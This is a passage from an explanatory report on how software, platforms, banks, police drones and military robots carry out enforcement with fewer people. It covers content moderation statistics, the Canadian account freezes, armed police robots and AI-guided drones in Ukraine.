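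The central government has tried to correct abuses. Chinese media reported in 2021 that cameras at one confusing motorway junction in Foshan had caught hundreds of thousands of drivers. In February 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local authorities to review their enforcement cameras by the end of the year and stop using any that were unlawful, substandard or unnecessary. Yet the Shanghai evaluators found in 2026 that 178 sites on minor roads performed poorly and that the traffic police still had no set procedure for switching off ineffective cameras.

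An earlier national campaign, in 2023, targeted improper enforcement across road traffic and transport. In Yushu, a Tibetan prefecture in Qinghai province, the transport bureau's *玉树州交通运输执法领域突出问题专项整治行动工作方案* (2023) put the bureau's director in charge of correcting its officers. That may help him impose discipline, but it gives him little reason to expose much misconduct.

Some cities have also built a warning into the software. *柔性执法传递法治温度*, an article on the website zgm.cn, describes a driver in Shijiazhuang who parked illegally outside a restaurant in April 2024. A police device photographed the car, and the system sent him a text message asking him to move it. Drivers who move immediately are not fined. This restores some of the leniency a patrol officer could have shown, and every driver gets it, polite or not. But the police department decides when to offer the warning and can withdraw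 it from everybody at once.

### What automation improves

Equal treatment is the strongest argument for automation. When a computer calculates student grants, the result doesn't depend on who arrived by car or who can sew. Busch and Henriksen's *Digital discretion* reviewed 44 articles and concluded that replacing or guiding officials' judgement with technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. However, applying the same rule to everyone isn't fair if the rule itself is unfair, as with the Dutch risk model.

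Automation can also reduce corruption, since a driver can't bribe a camera, though he may find somebody else to bribe, such as the clerk who reviews the photographs. The best evidence comes from the payment of benefits. In a large experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that biometric payment cards reduced the amount of money that went missing from a public works scheme without excluding people who were entitled to it. In their later study of food rations in Jharkhand, however, biometric checks did not reduce theft on average, and they cut the benefits of people who hadn't linked an identity number to their ration card.

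Automation is also cheaper, at least for simple violations. Shanghai's traffic police spent 58.4 million yuan on building, maintaining and connecting their cameras in 2025. That is about 10,700 yuan per site, a small fraction of one officer's annual pay, though it excludes the cost of reviewers. Wrong decisions can erase such savings. After refunds, Robodebt had cost the government about half a billion dollars more than it brought in.

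### AI agents

All the systems described so far decide cases by applying rules written in advance, apart from the Dutch risk model, which only chose whom to check. Language models could extend automation to laws that require judgement, because they can read a letter about a sick child or a lost job and respond to its contents. Governments could then show leniency in individual cases again without bringing back officials who might refuse an order.

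Governments have so far mostly used such tools to support officials' decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for benefit advances, and an official makes the decision. But an internal analysis in 2024 found that the model selected people of some ages and nationalities more often than others.

Tax authorities have also begun to use AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. In November 2025 the American Internal Revenue Service, which had lost about a quarter of its staff that year, began to introduce agents from the software company Salesforce in its legal, appeals and taxpayer-advocate offices. A Salesforce executive said the agents would not make final decisions or pay out money. But in appeals offices, officials still review individual cases after a computer has decided them, and an official with too many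 cases may read the agent's summary instead of the file.

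## How do platforms and payment firms enforce rules without people?

A tax office can collect a debt without a bailiff by sending an order to the debtor's employer or bank. A bank can enforce its own rules directly, by changing an entry in its records so that the customer's card stops working in every shop. This is enforcement by exclusion, which means imposing a rule by cutting off access to an account, a payment or a service, without physical force.

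Exclusion combines two steps of the enforcement chain, deciding the sanction and carrying it out. A police chief who decides to clear a square needs hundreds of officers to do it, but when a platform's software suspends a user, the decision takes effect at once and no employee has to face her. As in the automated Dutch student grants agency, only the people who design the system or handle complaints can be lenient.

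### From upload to suspension

When someone uploads a photograph to a large platform, software usually reduces it to a short code, or hash, and searches for similar codes in a list made from pictures the platform has already banned. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped develop to find images of child abuse, still recognises a picture after somebody has resized it, but matching can't find a picture that nobody has listed.

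Platforms use classifiers to find new violations. A classifier is a model trained on reviewers' past decisions that scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform chooses what to do at each score. It might automatically delete posts above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. If it lowers the upper threshold to 0.8, it immediately needs fewer reviewers but deletes more posts that break no rule. A firm can therefore automate more of its decisions without better technology.

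Language models can judge many of the posts that used to go to human reviewers, because they can compare a post with the written rule. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, expects them to handle satire and new slang better than classifiers do. A firm can also impose a new rule much faster by changing a model's instructions than by training thousands of reviewers, some of whom will misunderstand the rule or apply it half-heartedly.

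Penalties can build up automatically too. On YouTube, a channel that gets a strike can't upload for a week. A second strike within 90 days of the first stops uploads for two weeks, and after a third, YouTube deletes the channel. Users can appeal, with varying success. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how TikTok's automated systems flagged the charity's video, which was meant to encourage critical thinking, for "violent and criminal behaviour". The charity appealed and lost. TikTok lifted the strike only after someone at Full Fact completed a quiz on the guidelines, and the video stayed down.

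### How many decisions are automatic?

The best public figures come from reporting under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. A platform that restricts a post or an account must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains. Platforms must also file each decision in a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms labelled 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

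That figure is probably too low for social media. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the decisions that eight large social networks filed in the second half of 2025 with the firms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions as fully automated, although their reports described extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it had made them almost instantly. TikTok labelled most of its decisions as fully automated.

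TikTok's worldwide figures suggest that the remaining manual work can shrink quickly. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175 million videos, 87% of them through automated detection, according to the South African news site IT-Online. In the next quarter it removed 184 million, 97% of them through automated detection, based on IT-Online's figures. Unless TikTok changed how it counts, removals by other means fell from about 23 million to 6 million. It restored about 4.8% of the videos in both quarters, so the extra automation doesn't seem to have led to more successful complaints, but that share leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged.

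### Errors and appeals

The social networks must also report to the EU how accurate their software is. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of all violations that the software caught. The table gives the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for five platforms.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
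| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube probably calculated recall differently from the other firms, because software that missed 99.85% of violations would be useless. The firms also measured their own performance, and three of the eight reported results by country although the EU had asked for them by language.

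Even with high precision, enforcement at this scale produces many errors. Facebook reported about 184 million decisions made on its own initiative in those six months. If 4% were wrong, it made more than seven million mistakes in the EU alone.

Meta prefers to report that it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the content people posted worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. That figure is a poor measure of how often removals are correct, because most posts are harmless and never come up for removal. The trade site Global Dating Insights reports that Meta's precision, the share of removals that were correct, was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the same quarter, so about one Instagram removal in eight was wrong. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article on a conservative American news site, puts the number of mistakes at 36.5 million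 on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

Appeals correct some wrong decisions. Users contested 165 million decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Wrongly punished users are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower than 30%. The Commission also found that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so the same firm nearly always wrote the rule, judged the violation, imposed the penalty and heard the user's appeal.

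Under Article 20(6) of the Act, platforms must decide those appeals under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff, and not solely on the basis of automated means". This duty begins only once a user appeals. What supervision requires is also open to argument, since a person could read every appeal or only check a sample of the software's answers. Reading them all would be affordable. At two minutes each, 165 million appeals over two years would keep about 1,700 full-time reviewers busy across all the platforms, although a contested account suspension may need much more than two minutes.

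A user who loses the appeal can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But platforms don't have to follow these rulings, according to Courthouse News. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, says that in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, platforms don't supply the content it needs to review their decision.

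### Moderators and their veto

Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over repetitive review work during the next few years and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. By June, Meta had moved about half of its requests for human review to language models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. For some kinds of content, it planned to exceed 90% by the end of the year.

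Staff numbers have fallen too. Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, though these cuts went far beyond moderation. In November, employees told The Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their members, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They also said the software misread context, especially in languages other than English.

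Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests whose method Meta hasn't described. The opposing evidence is also weak. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The number may have risen because the group became better known, and its records don't show that AI caused the suspensions.

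The cuts reduce what moderators could achieve by refusing to work. In July 2025 TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace their department of about 150 people with software and contractors. When people reviewed most posts, a strike like this would have left a growing backlog of unreviewed posts. Now most removals continue without moderators. Moderators have also helped to train their replacements, because the language models learned from reviewers' past decisions.

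Meta may also have freed itself from a supplier that could disrupt its moderation. It had used Google's Gemini for moderation and customer support, but in 2026 it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Google could have raised its prices or withdrawn access, and Meta can manage its own engineers more easily than an outside supplier.

### Payments

Banks and card companies exclude people on the state's behalf as well as their own. A bank compares the names on a payment with lists of people under sanctions, allowing for different spellings. Its software also looks for patterns that suggest money laundering, such as many small cash deposits followed by a transfer abroad. Analysts review the alerts, more than 90% of which are false by common industry estimates. Large banks therefore still employ thousands of analysts, which makes payment screening less automatic than content moderation.

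A payment stays blocked unless one of these analysts lets it through, and they have little reason to take that risk. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions, while a bank that turns away an innocent customer usually loses only that customer.

Customers can seldom argue, because many countries forbid banks to tell them that they have been reported to the authorities. In Britain, banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. After a public row over the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023, the government drew up new rules. For contracts made from late April 2026, banks must give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. Customers can complain to the bank and then to an ombudsman, but they may go without the account in the meantime.

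### Canada's account freezes

Canada used its banks to enforce an emergency order in February 2022, after lorry drivers and others protesting against Covid rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Local towing firms had refused to remove the lorries, partly because truckers were their customers and partly because they feared reprisals. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. An Economic Order under the Act required banks, without a court order, to stop serving anyone involved in the blockades and to report their accounts to the police.

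The banks complied within days, freezing about 280 accounts containing roughly C$8 million. They had less reason to refuse than the towing firms. Tow-truck drivers had to face angry protesters in person, who could note the name on the truck, while bank employees worked from a list the police had sent. The order also protected banks from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. Firms abroad had more freedom, and the American fundraising site GiveSendGo publicly rejected an Ontario court's order to freeze donations.

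After the freezes, police from across the country still had to clear the streets between 18 and 20 February, and the government ended the emergency on the 23rd. Some protesters may have left to get their money back, but the police operation followed the freezes so closely that nobody can say how many.

Courts later ruled against the government. According to JURIST's *Federal Court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024), the trial judge held that freezing an account is a "seizure" and that these seizures were unreasonable because they followed no objective standard. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed that the government had no legal authority to invoke the Act. It also ruled that making banks disclose customers' accounts without a warrant had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Mondaq's *Federal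 Court of Appeal upholds finding of no emergency*, a law-firm commentary, quotes the court's description of the banks as "effectively deputized" to act for the police. These rulings may deter a future government, but the first came almost two years after the banks had released the accounts, and the second almost four years after.

Some governments have made this kind of cooperation routine. Local law in a few countries requires Meta to restrict content automatically and at scale. Meta restricted more than 27 million items under local laws in the second half of 2025, down from 35 million in the first half, mainly because it automatically blocked fewer items in Indonesia.

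### Dismissal by app

A ride-hailing company can dismiss a driver by closing his account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several such disputes on 4 April 2023. *April 2023*, a summary by the labour-research foundation WageIndicator, reports that in one case Uber told drivers it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and that they lost their income without any personal contact. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part had been little more than symbolic, so it treated the dismissals as automated decisions.

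According to WageIndicator, drivers for Ola, a rival of Uber, had asked to see the "fraud probability score" and earnings profile that Ola kept on them. The appeal court recognised the drivers' right to their data and to meaningful information about how the companies' automated systems matched rides, detected fraud and set prices, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*.

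These rulings entitled the drivers to information but didn't give them their jobs back. The court had rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding an explanation, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to obey the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

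The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This gives them something close to a legal right to refuse, although a reviewer with hundreds of cases a day may rarely use it.

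The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. According to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the platform then has to prove otherwise. This presumption could matter more than the review, because in many countries an employee can challenge an unfair dismissal however the employer made the decision.

Most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers can't yet rely on these rules. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft shortly before the deadline. The European Commission can take late governments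 to court, but that usually takes years.

### Is exclusion coercion?

It makes sense to distinguish closing an account from using police force. A user whom Instagram suspends can post on TikTok, a driver whom Uber rejects may find work with Bolt, and neither goes to prison. Firms also rely on the state for physical enforcement. If a driver who has lost his account won't return a leased car, or an Airbnb guest won't leave the flat, the owner needs a court and perhaps the police, whose officers can still refuse to act.

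Freezing a bank account is harder to defend as a refusal of service, because the money belongs to the customer. Refusing a service can also be coercive if people can't live without it. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that owners coerce others by withholding what they need, because the law stops those others from taking it. On this view, a firm's power depends mostly on how good the alternatives are. A driver removed from one app can join another, though he loses the high ratings he built up over years, whereas someone whom every bank refuses can't easily rent a flat or receive a salary.

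EU law gives residents a right to a basic bank account, subject to money-laundering checks, but two American companies dominate the card networks behind such accounts. The European Central Bank found that 13 of the then 20 euro countries depended entirely on international card schemes, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, for card payments in shops. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks without a court order, after it began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. By the time Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the card companies' local partner had broken its contract, the blockade had lasted more than two years.

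A government that can give orders to platforms and payment firms can enforce its rules against people outside its territory. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Guillou told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. No American officer had to enter France, and a French rival would have had to risk its own business with the United States to help him. He continued to sit as a judge, because closing his accounts couldn't keep him out of the courtroom.

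## How much police force can be used without an officer present?

Governments still send police officers to clear streets and jail people, because closing someone's account can do neither. Officers patrol, follow suspects, detain them and sometimes injure or kill them. By late 2026, officers at desks in some American cities were using drones for much of the patrolling and following, but detention had hardly changed. A few police forces have used machines that injure or kill, which are easier to build than machines that arrest, but law and public opposition have kept them rare in most democracies.

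### Drones that answer emergency calls

Many American police forces run "drone as first responder" programmes, in which drones wait in docks on the roofs of police and fire stations. An officer at a desk listens to emergency calls, picks one and launches a drone, which usually flies itself to the address. The officer watches the video and tells patrol officers what to expect. Chula Vista, California, began the first such programme in 2018. By 8 May 2026 its drones had flown more than 25,000 missions, according to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026), and had arrived before any patrol officer on 17,170 of them. On 4,629 missions, a little under one in five, patrol officers didn't need to come.

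Other cities report similar rates. Drones cleared about 20% of their calls without officers in Fresno (Fenley, *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*) and 21% in Cincinnati (Police1, *The hidden return on DFR*). The lowest rate is 10%, from a six-month trial in Los Angeles (NationGraph, *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*). The highest is 41%, in Lakewood, Colorado, but that figure comes from Skydio, which makes the drones.

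Most of these calls turned out to need no police work. In Cincinnati, a drone might find that the cars in a reported collision had already driven away. Schenectady, New York, avoided 497 dispatches, a third of its drone calls. The National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026) lists property checks and abandoned emergency calls among them. The drone replaced a trip on which the officer would probably have used no force.

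Police drone programmes are spreading quickly. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had permission from the aviation regulator to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, though some had not yet started, according to the American digital-rights group EFF. San Francisco's police were launching drones about 700 times a month by July, almost three times the previous year's rate, according to KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026).

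Drones can also follow people. *Milwaukee Police Send Out the Drones* (Urban Milwaukee, 2026) describes a sergeant who, from his desk, spoke to a man who had allegedly violated a restraining order, then tracked him by drone as he ran to a petrol station, where an officer arrested him. Drones are less able to follow fast cars. The model that police use in St Cloud, Florida, flies at 35 to 40 miles an hour and covers two miles on a charge, according to *‘No-brainer’: Fla. city launches DFR program ahead of expansions* (Reyes, 2025).

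Fresno's drones can play recorded announcements, which a lieutenant there finds useful for moving homeless people off private property. People who leave when they hear one probably expect an officer to come if they stay.

Drone pilots keep some of the veto that patrol officers had. In Dallas they judge for themselves which calls deserve a drone, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*, so a pilot could ignore a call he thought trivial or unjust. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from an American programme that evaluates police technology, describes dispatch with no human involvement as the next step, so pilots may lose that choice.

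### Patrol robots

Robots on the ground do much less. In 2021 Singapore tested two wheeled robots for three weeks in a housing and shopping district, where they looked for smokers and badly parked bicycles, displayed warnings and alerted a control room. In 2023, after more than five years of trials, the police put patrol robots on regular duty at Changi Airport. These can flash lights, sound a siren, raise a camera above a crowd and connect a passer-by to an officer, but they don't touch anyone.

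Most humanoid police robots have been demonstrations. Dubai's police presented one in 2017 that took crime reports and let people pay fines, and said robots would make up a quarter of the force by 2030. Nothing suggests the force is close to that target. In early 2025, videos showed a humanoid walking beside police officers in Shenzhen, mostly greeting the public. A robot that Hangzhou's traffic police placed at a junction in December 2025 did more practical work, signalling to traffic and reminding riders to wear helmets, but only cameras and human police could penalise drivers who ignored it.

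A robot can even add to officers' work. New York's police tried a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It couldn't use the stairs, and officers escorted it on its rounds. The city ended the trial after a few months.

### Why arrest is hard to automate

Fernández's *Called 911?* quotes a defence lawyer who says a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient". To arrest someone who resists, an officer has to reach the person, perhaps up a staircase and behind a locked door, then hold moving limbs, put on handcuffs, search pockets for a weapon and get the person into a car. The force required changes from second to second. A robot strong enough to overpower a frightened adult could also break his arm, and a weaker one would fail to restrain him.

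Robots still perform poorly at tasks much easier than restraining a person who resists. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in simulated household chores, the winning entry earned only about 26% of the available marks. Robots have probably improved since then, but there appears to be no published success rate for a robot restraining someone who resists.

Barricaded suspects have already defeated police robots. In March 2024, police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, sent a four-legged robot into a house after a gunman. He knocked it over, then shot it three times when it got up. Officers then used tear gas and arrested him. The robot was still useful, because he might otherwise have shot an officer.

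Restraint is also dangerous. An Associated Press investigation in 2024 counted more than 1,000 people who died over a decade after American police used force that wasn't meant to kill, many of them held face down. An officer has to notice when a prisoner has stopped struggling because he can't breathe, and people often miss it. A stun weapon would avoid a physical struggle, but it is unreliable, and someone would still have to handcuff the person afterwards. APM Reports, an investigative newsroom, found in 2019 that officers in some big American forces rated Tasers effective as little as 55% of the time.

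Crowds make this harder because bystanders can pull a prisoner free or tip a robot over, and they risk less by attacking a machine than by attacking an officer, whose colleagues will come to help. Evidence is probably the smallest obstacle. Video can often show what a suspect did better than an officer's memory, although somebody still has to collect the knife and account for it in court.

### Ways to avoid an arrest

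Police can sometimes restrict a person's movements without holding him. An electronic tag on the ankle finds its position by satellite and reports it over the phone network. Software alerts a monitoring centre if the wearer breaks a curfew or enters a forbidden area. But the tag can't stop him from leaving, and he can cut it off. Someone also has to fit it. After a new contractor took over tagging in England and Wales in 2024, delays left hundreds of offenders without the tags they should have been wearing.

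Vehicles are easier to stop. Since 2009 the American company OnStar has been able to slow a stolen car remotely by cutting its engine power. Police request this once an officer has the car in sight, and an OnStar employee sends the command. Some car lenders fit devices that stop the engine from starting if a borrower misses a payment, without police involvement. Electronic locks can shut a tenant out of a building, and staff in a control room can use them to seal a prison wing.

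Area-denial weapons keep people away from a place. The American military developed one that uses a beam to heat the skin painfully from hundreds of metres away. It sent the weapon to Afghanistan in 2010 but withdrew it unused. During the protests in Washington in June 2020, a military police officer asked the National Guard whether it had one of these beams, and it did not. The public learned of the request because Adam DeMarco, a Guard officer, disclosed it to Congress.

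Most of these methods work because people expect officers to come if they disobey, so they save the most officers when few people disobey at the same time. Suppose a city uses electronic tags to enforce a curfew on 1,000 people, and 50 of them break it in a week. The police need to make 50 arrests, which is far less work than guarding 1,000 homes. If all 1,000 go out on the same night, the software will report every violation correctly, but the police will be as outnumbered as they would have been without it.

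### Armed machines

In July 2016 a gunman who had killed five police officers in Dallas held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, the police chief, David Brown, decided to use a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive. An officer had to steer the robot close to the gunman, and the explosion killed him. "Other options would have exposed the officers to grave danger," Brown said, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. It was probably the first time that American police had killed someone with a robot.

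In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill people with explosives. They held the vote because a Californian law required local approval for military-style police equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill* (2022), only a few senior officers could have authorised such use, and the department's dozen working robots had never been used this way. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision the following week in a second vote that is normally a formality (Tweakers, *Politie San Francisco mag toch geen robots inzetten die mensen kunnen doden*). In a later article, EFF calls San Francisco the first city to ban deadly force by police robots, but says a sound policy would also cover drones and weapons such as pepper spray and Tasers.

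Axon, which makes the Taser, had meanwhile asked its ethics board about putting the weapon on a drone. The board spent more than a year considering a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun, and then advised against it by 8 votes to 4. Weeks later a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, with cameras to trigger them. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned four days later, writing in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings.

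Axon suspended the project, so the nine advisers had at least delayed the weapon despite having no formal power. But the company could replace them, and it set up a new advisory council led by one of its own executives. In 2023 it bought a maker of indoor drones and said it was still exploring Taser-armed drones but had none to sell, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In November 2026 it announced another $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, which would raise its stake to about 37%, according to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026). The deal concerns camera drones, but it makes Axon, the Taser's manufacturer, the exclusive distributor for a leading supplier of police drones in the United States and Canada.

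A smaller firm got armed drones into schools first. Deltona High School in Florida began using a system called Campus Guardian Angel in the autumn of 2026, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. When a teacher presses an alarm, pilots in Austin, Texas, launch drones from boxes in the corridors. The drones can spray pepper gel or ram an attacker at up to 60 miles an hour. Nobody has used them in a real shooting, they can't break through doors, and an attacker could shoot them down. The chief executive says the firm will ask local police before using force but won't wait for permission in an emergency. Private employees in another state would then decide whether to injure someone in the school.

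American legislators have mostly not barred police from using force without an officer present. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill banning armed robots that made no exception for the police. In his veto message, quoted in Police Magazine, he noted that officers already use robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against barricaded suspects. A Senate bill introduced in 2026 would set up a federal trial of police drones with non-lethal weapons, according to the Office of Senator Jim Justice.

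Governments elsewhere have gone further. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remotely controlled turrets in the occupied West Bank that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi, though large numbers of police still held the barricades. Some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down.

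Haiti has used lethal drones for policing more than any other country. In March 2025 a task force set up by the prime minister began attacking gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince, with small explosive drones, and killed hundreds of people within months. A strike in September 2025, reportedly aimed at a gang leader's birthday gathering, killed at least eight children. The drones could kill people in streets that the police were afraid to enter but couldn't hold those streets, and gangs still controlled most of the city at the end of the year.

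### Would a remote operator refuse?

Remotely controlled machines still need people, though the number per machine is falling. A traditional police drone often needed a pilot and a second officer to watch the aircraft. St Cloud's pilot works alone, and Fresno's police say that one trained pilot can fly several drones. The school system is much more labour-intensive, judging by Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*.

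| Operation | Machines | People controlling them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police drone flown by sight | 1 | Often 2 officers |
| St Cloud's rooftop drone | 1 | 1 officer |
| Milwaukee's drone squad | 3 | 5 officers, not yet round the clock |
| One school-drone response | Several | Pilots, plus about 7 people who track the attacker, watch cameras, command and talk to police and staff |

Distance from the target probably makes refusal less likely. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when they were close to the victim, and also when their orders came by telephone. Of the 40 volunteers in each version of the experiment, 26 went to the last switch when the victim was in another room, 16 when he was in the same room, and 12 when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. A drone pilot is far from the target and may sit a few desks from his supervisor, the combination in which Milgram's volunteers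 obeyed most.

Axon's former advisers similarly feared that operators would feel less responsible and use more force, because people would look like figures on a screen and teams would share the decision. They based this judgement on research into military drones, and nobody has yet tested it on police pilots. Remote operators may instead use less force, because an officer who isn't in danger can wait. In 2019 a Chula Vista pilot saw that a man reported to have a gun was lighting a cigarette with it, and warned the officers before they reached him.

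Studies of military drone crews have measured distress, but none seems to have counted how many crew members refused to fire. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American drone operators in 2014 and found that 4.3% had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress, a lower rate than among soldiers returning from war zones. Some crew members have spoken out against the strikes, including four veterans who wrote to President Obama in 2015.

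Drone pilots who quit the US Air Force limited what their commanders could order, though many left because of long hours rather than in moral protest. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the Air Force was losing about 240 drone pilots a year and training only about 180, and that it would cut its daily combat patrols from 65 to 60. A city that needs five pilots could replace them far more easily, because it can transfer officers from patrol, as Cincinnati did.

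## How much do armed forces still depend on soldiers' cooperation?

Armies still need soldiers' cooperation for nearly everything except a few stages of an attack. By late 2026 software could suggest targets faster than people could check them. Some drones could steer themselves through the last part of an attack, and at least one had apparently chosen its own target on arrival. But soldiers still armed, launched, supplied and repaired the machines, and only soldiers could occupy a town. Ukraine, which uses robots at the front on a very large scale, is also short of infantry. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Robots that carry ammunition to the front may be replacing some of these soldiers as well as protecting those who remain.

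### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the "kill chain". The table shows how software and people divided the work in the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

| Step | What software does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Searches drone video, phone data and intelligence records | Launch reconnaissance drones, tap phones, question prisoners |
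| Identify | Recognises vehicles and aircraft, marks people or buildings as likely targets | Check the suggestion, sometimes for only a few seconds |
| Decide | Suggests which targets to attack | Approve or reject the strike |
| Attack | Steers some drones after an operator has chosen the target | Arm and launch weapons, fly most drones and aircraft |
| Assess | Stores and sorts video of the strike | Judge what it hit and whether to repeat it |

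Ukraine's newest interceptors, small drones that destroy incoming attack drones, automate most of the fourth step. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the defence ministry said in June 2026 that the operator picks the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor can then do the rest. In October the ministry announced software, developed with a NATO centre, that predicts Russian drone attacks and helps plan artillery fire.

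Ukrainian drone units upload video of their hits, and analysts who confirm the hits award points that the units can spend on new equipment. A pilot who misses on purpose therefore leaves his unit with fewer points to spend on drones, and his commander can watch the recording. Shirking is usually the safest way to refuse, but it is riskier for these pilots than it was for an infantryman who deliberately fired over the enemy's heads.

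### Drones that finish the attack alone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from a camera in the nose. Jammers near the target often cut the radio link in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian firms put such software on small chips that fit many kinds of drone. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that the Bumblebee, built by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can still hit its target after losing contact with its pilot.

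Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, has estimated that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of pilots could hit about five times as many targets. But Bondar found that Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly two million. Ukrainian leaders said that the country's industry could make four million drones of all kinds in 2025.

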